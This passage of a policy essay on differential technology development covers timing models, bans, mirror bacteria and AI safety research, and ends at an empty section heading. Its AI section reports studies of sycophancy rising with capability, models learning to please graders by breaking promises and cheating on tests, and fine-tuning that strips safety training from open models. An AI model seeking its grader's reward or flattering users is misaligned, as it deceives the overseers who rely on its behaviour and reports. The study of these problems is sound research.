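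For such technologies, the principle is a better argument for funding defences than for delaying the technology as a whole. But nobody can prepare a specific defence against a misuse that nobody has thought of. A defence may also depend on the technology that creates the danger. If a bank's fraud detector uses the same kind of AI as the fraudsters, delaying that AI will delay the detector too.

Parson describes a related difficulty with "weakly defined" technologies, such as AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. People use one name for a varied collection of activities and then argue about whether the whole collection is dangerous. Laws written for such a broad category can cover harmless work and miss dangerous work. For example, researchers easily got around clumsy legislation on cloning and stem cells. A funder will get a more useful answer by asking about a particular capability,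 such as imitating a relative's voice on the telephone.

Parson also recommends asking how people might want to use a new capability, and accepting disciplined speculation about those uses as a respectable part of risk assessment. Governments might then have to restrict some technologies early, on weak evidence, and revise the restrictions as they learn more. Parson would give more of this authority to technically competent bodies, even though this would mean some loss of democratic control. Genus and Stirling draw almost the opposite lesson from Collingridge and want expert judgement to face more public challenge.

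Public involvement could improve the forecast as well as make the decision fairer, which is a practical reason to side at least partly with Genus and Stirling. Engineers usually know best whether a language model can write a convincing fake letter from a bank, but police officers, bank clerks and previous victims may know more about how a thief would use it.

### Late in a technology's spread

The 2022 claim that the principle can still help late in a technology's spread is easiest to defend as Sandbrink and colleagues worded it in the forum summary, which limits it to "some harmful technologies". Waiting largely removes the need to predict harms. The backers of solar power, for example, did not need to predict that burning coal would cause pollution. Late action can also do a lot of good if the harm accumulates with use. Suppose a technology does 10 units of damage a year for 50 years, and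 a substitute would halve the damage once available. A substitute that arrives after 10 years prevents 200 of the 500 units, and one that arrives after 30 years still prevents 100.

Regulation often follows the same pattern. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. Parson observes that supporters of controls often lose the first dispute or two, but their case gets stronger as the pollution grows and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Delaying controls is acceptable only if the environment can recover, and some damage is permanent.

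The claim is weakest when a single use could cause a catastrophe. Once somebody has published a method for making a pandemic virus, a safer research method comes too late, because people still have the old one. Defences such as protective equipment can still help. Nuclear weapons are an intermediate case. The code locks arrived well after the first bombs, but they were still worth having because the government controlled the weapons and could modify them.

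## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The restated principle's second condition is that somebody must have enough influence over when one technology arrives relative to another. Even a perfect forecast is no use to a funder who cannot change when either the dangerous technology or the protective one arrives.

### A model of the gap

Suppose a new technology has a probability *p*, say 2%, of causing a disaster each year until a complete defence arrives. If the defence arrives *n* years after the technology, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a longer delay means a greater risk.

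| What people do | Yearly risk | Length of gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 10 years | 18% |
| Bring the defence forward, or delay the technology, by six years | 2% | 4 years | 8% |
| Develop a substitute that halves use of the technology | 1% | 10 years | 10% |
| Halve its use and shorten the gap | 1% | 4 years | 4% |

The table is based on four assumptions that are often false: the defence works completely, the yearly risk stays constant, risk is proportional to use, and people can move one date without moving the other.

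Few defences are complete. If this one blocks only 80% of the risk, the remaining 0.4% a year adds up to another 18% over the next fifty years, as much as the risk during the ten-year gap.

The yearly risk usually rises as a technology becomes cheaper and more people learn to use it. Suppose it is 1% for the first five years and 3% for the next five, which still gives a total of about 18%. Bringing the defence forward by six years removes the most dangerous years and leaves a total risk of 4%. Delaying the technology by six years may achieve much less. If the risk rises because of general progress, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, that progress will continue during the delay. The remaining four years will each carry a 3% risk, or 11% in total.

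The risk from coal is roughly proportional to its use, since burning half as much produces half as much carbon dioxide. But if one person with a published method can start a pandemic, halving the number of laboratories that use the method will not halve the danger.

The two dates also tend to move together when the defence and the danger depend on the same techniques, as vaccines and engineered viruses do. If delaying the dangerous technology by six years delays the defence by four, the gap shrinks only from ten years to eight, and the risk falls only from 18% to 15%.

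### Speeding up: solar power

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the standard examples of governments speeding up a technology. In the chapter *Differential technology development*, Sandberg estimates that each probably saved a decade or more, but he thinks they are bad examples because they were part of arms races and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

Solar power is a better guide to what ordinary policy can do. Its early backers worried that fossil fuels would run out, and later ones worried about pollution and climate change. Panels were expensive for decades, but their price fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume produced, and they eventually became competitive. Many manufactured goods follow a similar curve, which Wright described for aircraft in 1936, partly because workers get better at the job and firms standardize and redesign the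 product.

Each doubling of total installed capacity cuts the price of a panel by 20%, so the price halves after slightly more than three doublings. That takes about nine years if capacity doubles every three years, but about six if governments subsidize enough extra panels to make it double every two. Early doublings also cost much less because they require fewer panels. If the world has installed one unit of capacity, a 20% fall in price takes one more unit, but if it has installed 1,000, the same fall takes another 1,000.

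Governments did subsidize solar power while it was uncompetitive. Germany, for example, guaranteed panel owners a price for their electricity well above the market rate. It is harder to say how much of the fall in panel prices these policies caused. The curve relates price to volume but doesn't separate cause from effect, since low prices also increase sales. Some of the fall might also have come from research that would have happened anyway. Still, it is hard to see who else would have bought enough expensive panels to get through the early doublings, apart from a few customers with special needs, such as satellite operators. Sandberg observes that competition and a shared vision have rarely been enough on their own for green technology.

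Regulation can also speed up the development of a substitute. Gans (2024) points out in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that when governments acted against ozone-destroying refrigerants and leaded petrol, they encouraged customers to adopt the alternatives and scientists to improve them.

Gans also gives the example of early nuclear reactors. Those cooled with heavy water had lower running costs than those using ordinary water, and were probably safer. But the designers of American nuclear submarines chose ordinary water, and private companies everywhere except Canada did the same. The other designs then fell so far behind that switching became expensive. A funder who wants to change the order of two technologies should therefore act before one of them has most of the investment, trained engineers and technical standards.

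Technologies respond differently to funding. Solar power needed heavy investment before it took off, whereas the first studies in a neglected field often teach researchers a great deal at little cost. A small funder will usually do better with the neglected field. Sandberg adds that unglamorous work is often a good sign. He also notes that some inventions, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, could have been built long before anyone made the effort, so there may be useful protective technologies that people could already build.

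### Slowing down: when bans work

Sandberg's chapter surveys a wide range of attempts to restrict technology. None was watertight, but some worked much better than others.

| Technology | Result of the restriction | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few countries have acquired them | Making them requires scarce materials and difficult engineering |
| Blinding laser weapons | A treaty in force since 1998 has wide support | Armed forces have shown little interest |
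| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries have held | Very few people want it |
| Strong encryption | American export controls largely failed in the 1990s | Anyone can copy computer code |
| Recreational drugs | Production and use remain widespread | Demand is strong and laboratories can be small |

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in secret, have strong reasons to want it, or answer to many authorities.

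Some of the successes may have caused little delay. If almost nobody wants to clone a human being, a law against it prevents very little. Nuclear weapons are better evidence that a technology can be delayed, since many governments had reasons to want them.

It is easier to stop people researching a technology than using it, because most scientists work openly and depend on grants and the good opinion of others. That helps a government that wants to delay a technology nobody has developed yet. American secrecy orders on patents, for example, continued to reduce follow-on inventions even after officials lifted them. But a clumsy ban can stop the wrong people for the same reason. Drug laws drastically reduced scientific study of the banned drugs, while smugglers and underground chemists went on innovating. A ban that slows the people working on a defence more than those creating the danger will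 widen the gap between the two.

A government can sometimes avoid this by restricting a service that the harmful use depends on. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Determined gamblers could still get around the rule, but no large online market aimed at Americans developed. Companies that sell synthetic DNA are in a similar position, because they can refuse suspicious orders without hindering most legitimate biologists.

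### Mirror life

Since 2024, a group of scientists has been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, a technology that nobody has yet built. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things overwhelmingly use just one form of each, and all known life has "right-handed" DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes the fear that antibodies and antibiotics would not work on such a bacterium and that natural predators would not detect it. It could then spread through people, livestock, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop it.

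In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars for a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life but later changed their minds.

They joined a warning that 38 scientists published in December 2024, in *Science* and a long technical report. The scientists called for a moratorium, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Some of them wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they rarely call for bans, but that work to develop mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

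The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington disagreed, saying in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising the alarm so early. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that other researchers shared this second doubt.

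Ellington may well be right that the first mirror bacterium would be very fragile. But Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who helped start the investigation, thinks it would be easy to engineer hardier versions with existing methods. The objection about timing is less persuasive. Nobody's job or medical treatment depends on mirror bacteria yet, so stopping now is far less disruptive than stopping after an industry has grown up around them.

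In November 2026 mirror life still did not exist, and Glickstein (2026) wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to thirty years. But the geneticist George Church told Harvard Magazine that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start developing it from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

No research group is known to be building a mirror organism, but *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories have said they aim to make a viable mirror cell.

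Official restrictions are still limited. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, warns against reading it as a general ban on privately funded work. A government working group will explore further measures for private research, according to ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). In Britain, UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of risky research, which is a much weaker measure than refusing to fund it.

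Relying on federal funding to restrict research has a discouraging precedent. In 1996 Congress banned federal support for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, but private funders kept embryonic stem cell research going, and several states paid for it to keep scientists from moving abroad. Stem cells offered hope to millions of patients, though, while few people want mirror bacteria. By Sandberg's criteria, a ban on mirror bacteria research has a good chance of working for now, because the work is difficult, expensive and unpopular.

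Those advantages will probably fade. Laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that further progress could lower the cost and let more people try to make a whole mirror organism. The board wants a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before that happens.

No single authority could enforce such lines, so Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work with China on shared restraint and commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. If any country succeeded, it would endanger every country, including itself, so copying a rival would not protect anyone.

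Mirror life also differs from Bostrom's case of a weapon that arrives before its defence, because an adequate defence may never arrive. John Glass, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, told Scientific American that none of the group had thought of a countermeasure effective enough to save the biosphere. They considered mirror viruses that would kill mirror bacteria, but judged them unlikely to be sufficient. If no defence ever arrives, a ten-year delay only postpones the same danger by ten years. This is a strong reason to seek a halt, and it explains why "delay or halt" in the later versions of the restated principle is better advice for some technologies than "delay".

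Individual mirror molecules are a partial substitute for mirror organisms, however. They cannot reproduce, and the UN board considers their risks low. They also seem to last longer in the body than ordinary molecules, which could make them useful as medicines. A funder can therefore pursue much of the medical benefit without making an organism.

Unfortunately, the molecules could also be used to build a mirror cell. Other biologists who have no interest in mirror life are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and Ireland reports a warning from late 2025 that the two lines of research could together make a mirror cell possible. Scientists cannot yet make mirror versions of the complex structures that assemble a cell's other parts, so it is sensible to stop before that step.

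The mathematician John von Neumann thought lines of this kind would never last. He wrote in 1955 that helpful and dangerous methods are too closely entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought efforts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes him and replies that even several years could be valuable if better defences are on the way. The timing model supports Clancy, since shortening the gap from ten years to five would cut the total risk from 18% to about 10%. Clancy's reply is much weaker for mirror life, because nobody knows of a defence that might arrive during the delay.

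### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint is also difficult because one person who disagrees can undo it. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a new organism, and releasing it would be a mistake. Each considers the evidence honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases the organism is about 65%. With fifty laboratories, it is over 99%. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse, a term from an earlier paper he wrote with Bostrom and Thomas Douglas.

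The usual remedy is for the laboratories to share their evidence or decide together. If all ten agreed to release the organism only when at least six of them favoured it, the chance of a mistake would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. That figure assumes their mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same flawed study, they may all be wrong at once, and a vote will help very little.

Protective projects benefit from the same arithmetic. If ten funders each have only a 10% chance of recognizing a good idea for a new defence, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pay for it, and the others cannot stop it. The investigation of mirror life began in much this way. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes describes how a single funder, Open Philanthropy, began supporting Esvelt's biosecurity work in 2019 after someone there suggested looking into mirror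 organisms. Esvelt came to suspect nobody had seriously examined the danger. In February 2022 he took his worries to a colleague, David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong, but Relman was troubled too.

But a funder can be mistaken about which projects are protective. Scientists who search for dangerous animal viruses believe they are preventing pandemics, while Esvelt roughly calculated that publishing their findings could cause far more pandemics than it prevents. A single funder can start such a search, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. A reasonable rule is to act alone only when a mistake would mostly waste the funder's own money. This rule would let a funder develop a new kind of mask alone, since it does little harm if nobody wears it, but not a self-spreading vaccine, which nobody could recall after its release.

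### Economic models

In an economic model by Gans, two versions of a new technology compete. Either might be harmful, and people can discover the harm only by using it. Suppose each version has a 40% chance of being harmful. If half the economy uses one version and no harm appears, the chance that it is harmful falls to 25%, while the chance for an unused version stays at 40%. A substitute may therefore seem safer than the technology it would replace only because hardly anyone has tried it.

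In the model, funders also have a reason to "double down" on the leading technology even when it might be harmful. Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 units of benefit, and any harm is 15 units. After one round, society should abandon a harmful technology, because it does 5 units more harm than good. After two rounds, society should keep it, because the benefit of 20 units exceeds the harm. Gans accepts that funding the alternative makes it easier to switch later, but scientists who work on the alternative cannot also improve the leading technology.

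This conclusion depends on the harm staying the same while the technology improves. If harm grew in proportion to benefit, two rounds of research would bring 20 units of benefit and 30 of harm, and the second round would make matters worse. A power station that can produce more electricity only by burning more coal is closer to this case. Gans also considers a version in which damage grows with output.

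In many of the cases Gans examines, making companies pay for the damage they cause works better than banning a technology or research on it in advance. Companies that expect to pay will consider a possible harm before anyone has proved it. This approach suits leaded petrol, but it suits engineered viruses much less. A company that started a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

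In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that can expand the use of a technology but never reduce it. The company and the regulator learn about the risks partly from wider use and partly from waiting. Wider use might irreversibly spread something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may also know more than the regulator and care less about harm to other people.

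Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge with only its own information, and raises the cap more slowly or more quickly as evidence comes in. A company that privately learns of a danger can always expand more slowly than the cap allows.

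Under this speed limit, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself, whatever the company secretly knows. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the technology has a finite number of possible sizes, the speed limit is also the only rule that offers this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

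The model becomes a version of differential technology development when Koh and Sanguanmoo allow a dangerous technology to become safe over time, for instance because somebody invents a vaccine. Waiting then gives people time to build defences as well as to learn, an argument also popular with leading AI companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that wider use of the technology never makes it safe sooner and may delay its becoming safe. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in this case.

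But the regulator in the model can enforce its cap perfectly and faces only one company. If ten countries can each develop the technology, the unilateralist's curse applies again. An adaptive limit also requires some warning before disaster. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early signs of mirror life, so the sensible speed limit for mirror organisms is zero.

Clancy asks more broadly whether people should want science as a whole to go faster. On Clancy's preferred estimate, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Faster science would also let people engineer deadlier viruses sooner. Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, Clancy finds that the benefits outweigh this harm as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year. In a world of eight billion, that is 12 million deaths a year,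 well above what forecasters expect.

The possible end of civilisation makes the answer much less clear. Clancy relies on a tournament in which 170 people, about half of them experts and half superforecasters with excellent records on short-term questions, debated such risks. The median expert gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster said 4%. They differed far more about extinction. Clancy estimates that the experts put the yearly risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. He leans towards the superforecasters, but in one version of the model, someone who trusts the experts and values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science.

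Both groups could still support getting defences sooner, though the experts would be willing to spend more on them. The forecasts matter a great deal to anyone deciding how fast all of science should go, but a funder who pays for better protective equipment brings forward a benefit without necessarily bringing forward the danger.

Speeding everything up could also reduce the risk. Clancy describes a model by Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period. In the timing example, if all research went twice as fast, the ten-year gap would last five years and the risk would fall to about 10%. At half the speed, the gap would last twenty years and the risk would rise to 33%. Slowing all research therefore lengthens the gap, unlike postponing it, which leaves the length unchanged. But the calculation assumes that the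 yearly risk stays at 2% however fast research goes. If faster research doubled the yearly risk to 4%, the total over five years would be about 18%, the same as over the original ten.

### The levers

The 2022 preprint lists research funding, regulation, philanthropy and corporate social responsibility as ways to influence when technologies arrive. Public funders have the most money, and they can support defensive technologies and refuse to fund dangerous ones. A refusal works best when nobody else wants to pay, as embryonic stem cell research showed. But many scientific careers depend on public grants, so even a refusal that leaves other funding available can discourage people from entering a field.

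Regulators can delay a technology, hold it to a speed limit or make its developers liable for harm. They can also create a market for a substitute, as they did for unleaded petrol. Regulators are less useful at the start, when few people know about the technology and no one is pressing for a rule. Sandberg notes that established industries have often demanded restrictions, usually on their competitors. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry.

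Philanthropists can act earlier, because they don't have to persuade a legislature or wait for public concern. They can pay for an unfashionable defence or an investigation into a danger that may turn out to be imaginary. But they cannot forbid anything, and few could pay to manufacture and distribute a vaccine worldwide.

Companies can buy early versions of a safer product, which helps bring its price down, or decline to sell a dangerous one. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders without waiting for a law. But if its competitors don't, it will bear the cost of screening while anyone with bad intentions orders from them.

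## Safety technologies for AI

Companies matter even more when the risky technology is AI, because only a few of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, can build safety technologies into the most powerful models before anyone else uses them. They already put a lot of effort into this, partly because well-behaved models sell better. But a method that makes today's models safer may also bring more powerful ones sooner, which is a problem for the restated principle.

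### How developers modify a model

Developers make a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting text. At that stage it will continue harmful text, such as an insult or a recipe for poison, as readily as harmless text. Alignment training adjusts the weights again so that the model behaves as its developers intend. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, an AI model applying written principles makes many of the choices that people would otherwise make.

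Developers use alignment training against two risks. One is misuse, where somebody gets a model's help with a crime. The other is misalignment, where the model does harm while pursuing a goal that neither its developers nor users wanted.

Filtering training data mainly addresses misuse. Developers remove dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes how the Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. The institute left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model rated real human viruses as biologically implausible and was extremely bad at generating them.

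But the institute also published the model and its training code, so anyone can train it further on the missing viruses. The model's developers warned that this might defeat the filter. Gene therapists have a legitimate reason to do it, since they need viruses that enter human cells without triggering an immune response. Language models have the same weakness. Kevin Esvelt's group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a published one to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Once a company has released a model's weights, its safety technology works only if every user chooses not to undo it.

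Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out how it arrives at its answers. They hope to catch models that behave well for the wrong reasons, which nobody can detect from the good behaviour alone. Interpretability reduces risk only when a developer acts on the findings, for example by retraining the model.

### Safety before power

In his chapter on differential technology development, Sandberg argues that methods for making AI safe should arrive before AI becomes powerful. The idea predates the restated principle. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) quotes an earlier proposal by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that progress on AI safety should "outpace" progress on AI capability. The essay adds that developers in an arms race build in a hurry, so they are less likely to include safety measures.

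Sandberg's maxim about building security in from the start fits AI well. Unlike a carmaker whose car has a dangerous fault, an AI company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If a model's fault is that it resists correction, the company may not be able to fix even the copies it still controls.

The order is hard to achieve, though, because researchers learn a lot about safety from the systems they want to make safe. Alignment researchers need to study models that misbehave, just as car engineers needed to study crashes. AI companies often say they have to build better systems to make progress on alignment. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, accepts this if alignment means making a particular system do what people want, but he thinks building those systems is probably destabilizing because it also leads to much more capable systems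 that nobody has aligned. A realistic version of Sandberg's advice is to have safety methods working on each generation of models before anyone releases it or uses it to build the next.

### Safety that the market pays for

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on quantum computing and wrote a book about neural networks, is a sympathetic critic of alignment research. In the 2024 notes he counted successful alignment work as an example of differential technological development. But he also wrote in a footnote that some of this work had "plausibly sped up" artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He developed the objection in an essay in 2025 and again in the 2026 talk *Which Future?*

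Nielsen illustrates what he calls "market-supplied safety" with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this public failure helped persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI, which make models do what customers want and keep journalists and governments happier. He believes nearly all the alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals.

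Extra use can cancel the benefit of a safety technology, as it can with electric cars. If an alignment method halves the expected harm per use but triples the use of AI models, total harm rises by 50%. Revenue from the extra use also pays for more powerful models.

Events in 2026 provide some support for the view that safety technologies can speed up AI development. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. If poor safety makes companies slow down, better safety will let them speed up again.

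It is harder to say how much any particular method has accelerated AI. Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, defended the research in 2023, and Nielsen found the defence "thoughtful but unconvincing". Nielsen's argument also has some internal tension. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway because it was profitable, the outside researchers who helped them did little to speed up AI or make it safer. For a philanthropist, this limited effect is a better reason to avoid funding such work than the fear of acceleration, because the money could pay for something the market neglects.

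Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading AI company to "underinvest in safety". This is compatible with Nielsen's view that markets work well when customers notice a danger immediately and suffer from it themselves, as with air crashes. Nielsen thinks markets work badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on other people. Customers will soon notice an AI model that insults them, but they have no way to notice one that behaves well only while somebody is grading it.

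### Would an obedient AI be safe?

Nielsen also argues that a deep understanding of the world is inherently dual-use, an objection that would apply even if alignment work didn't speed anything up. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. The methods behind gene therapy are dual-use too, so a model that understands biology well enough to be really useful will also be dangerous.

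Alignment doesn't remove this danger, because somebody else can build a model without the restrictions. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that small teams can often outperform the leading systems of a few years earlier, and that armed forces are unlikely to want a model that refuses to help with weapons. An obedient model also obeys bad people, and Nielsen gives the example of a perfectly obedient and extraordinarily powerful system in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to acquire weapons to kill nearly everyone.

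By 2026 he had concluded that a powerful and stably aligned AI system was an "oxymoron". He compared aligning AI to making matches safe. Societies control fire with building materials, alarms and fire codes, and he thinks they similarly need to protect the world outside the AI system.

The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't entirely favour Nielsen. Safety matches light only when struck on a prepared surface. This doesn't stop arson, but it prevents accidents, which are closer to what worries people who fear misaligned AI. Nielsen himself defended imperfect protection when he argued for bans on technology in the 2024 notes, observing that the locks on his house are well worth having although they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. A company that keeps its weights secret and trains its model to refuse dangerous requests also provides imperfect protection. That protection won't last if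 equally capable models become freely available, but in the meantime others can work on defences.

The two objections are stronger together, because faster AI leaves less time to develop those defences. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in ten years, reliable alignment methods in fourteen, and good defences against AI-designed weapons in fifteen. The world would be exposed to misaligned AI for four years and to the weapons for five. Now suppose a new alignment method brings reliable alignment forward by three years, but also makes AI useful enough that powerful AI arrives a year earlier.

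| | Without the new method | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives | Year 10 | Year 9 |
| Reliable alignment arrives | Year 14 | Year 11 |
| Defences against AI-designed weapons arrive | Year 15 | Year 15 |
| Exposure to misaligned AI | 4 years | 2 years |
| Exposure to undefended weapons | 5 years | 6 years |

The method removes two years of exposure to misaligned AI and adds one year of exposure to the weapons. It is worth having unless a year of exposure to the weapons is more than twice as dangerous as a year of exposure to misaligned AI. Nielsen thinks the main threat is destructive power that is hard to defend against, so he might well reject the method, while someone who mostly fears misaligned AI would gladly accept it. The example also assumes that earlier AI does not bring the defences forward. If it brought them forward by a year as well, the method would not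 add to the time exposed to the weapons.

### Choosing research that adds little capability

A funder who accepts Nielsen's first objection can still support research that makes models safer without making them much more capable. Filtering training data is a promising candidate. Keeping a chatbot from learning how to grow dangerous viruses does not make it better at writing code, so the filter does little to help its developer compete.

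It can be hard to tell which research qualifies as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether supposed safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure something other than capability. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. If a company could raise its safety scores just by training a bigger model, the scores would be no use to a funder who wanted safety to advance faster than capability.

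Their main analysis covered 26 chat models. They collected each model's results on twelve capability tests, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these results that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score.

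Next, Ren and his co-authors ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking would lower the correlation from 100% to 90%. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

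| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
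| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

MT-Bench is the most relevant benchmark to Nielsen's argument, because it measures roughly what RLHF is meant to improve. Its correlation with capability was higher than the average correlation among the capability tests, so better results on such a test are weak evidence of differential progress.

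More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so ordinary progress was making the problem worse. The market may not correct this, since many customers probably enjoy being agreed with. Research on sycophancy therefore looks like a much better use of philanthropic money than further improving general helpfulness.

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate more strongly with capability than scores on tests of behaviour, but they warn against trusting such distinctions without measurement. For example, two parts of the same social bias test had correlations with capability of −37.3% and 76.8%.

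These correlations compare different models, so they don't measure the effect of applying a safety method to one model. The study gives the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score mostly tracked accuracy across models, with a correlation of 95.5%, but it can still be a fair way to compare methods on a single model. A funder should therefore ask for results on the same model before and after applying the method. If one method raises safety by ten points and capability by five, and another raises safety by eight and leaves capability unchanged, a funder worried about acceleration has a good reason to choose the second.

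A low correlation only partly answers Nielsen, because safety can help a company sell a model without making it more capable. Banks and hospitals may buy a model sooner if it discriminates less, and the revenue will pay for the next one. Ren et al. measured only the technical connection between safety and capability, not this commercial one, which is harder to measure and may be just as important.

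### Training a model to please its grader

Two years later, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, found a different problem with high safety scores (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). In alignment training, a grader scores the model's behaviour. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

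To distinguish reward-seekers from models that follow OpenAI's leadership, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The first copy would break the promise more often if the model was a reward-seeker, and the second would do so more often if it followed the leadership.

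They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its capabilities training, before any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

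The researchers could have described the grader's preferences in each task's instructions, but a capable model might recognize that as a test. In one transcript, a model gave the right answer by following the user's preference, but it did so because graders would reward that, which was the motive the researchers were trying to detect.

OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others, so the experiment does not show how often released models behave this way. But it is good evidence that training for capability can create a problem that safety training then has to remove.

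It may be difficult to train a model to follow its developers' intentions rather than predict what a grader will approve. Suppose a grader judges only 95 out of 100 answers as the developers would. A model that always follows the developers' intentions scores 95, while one that predicts the grader perfectly scores 100, so training on these scores favours the second model. A more accurate grader would reduce that model's advantage, but even a perfect grader would only make the two scores equal.

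Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work by Schoen and others, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Interpretability could help because some evidence of reward-seeking appears only in a model's internal calculations, not in its written reasoning.

### How mature the methods were in 2026

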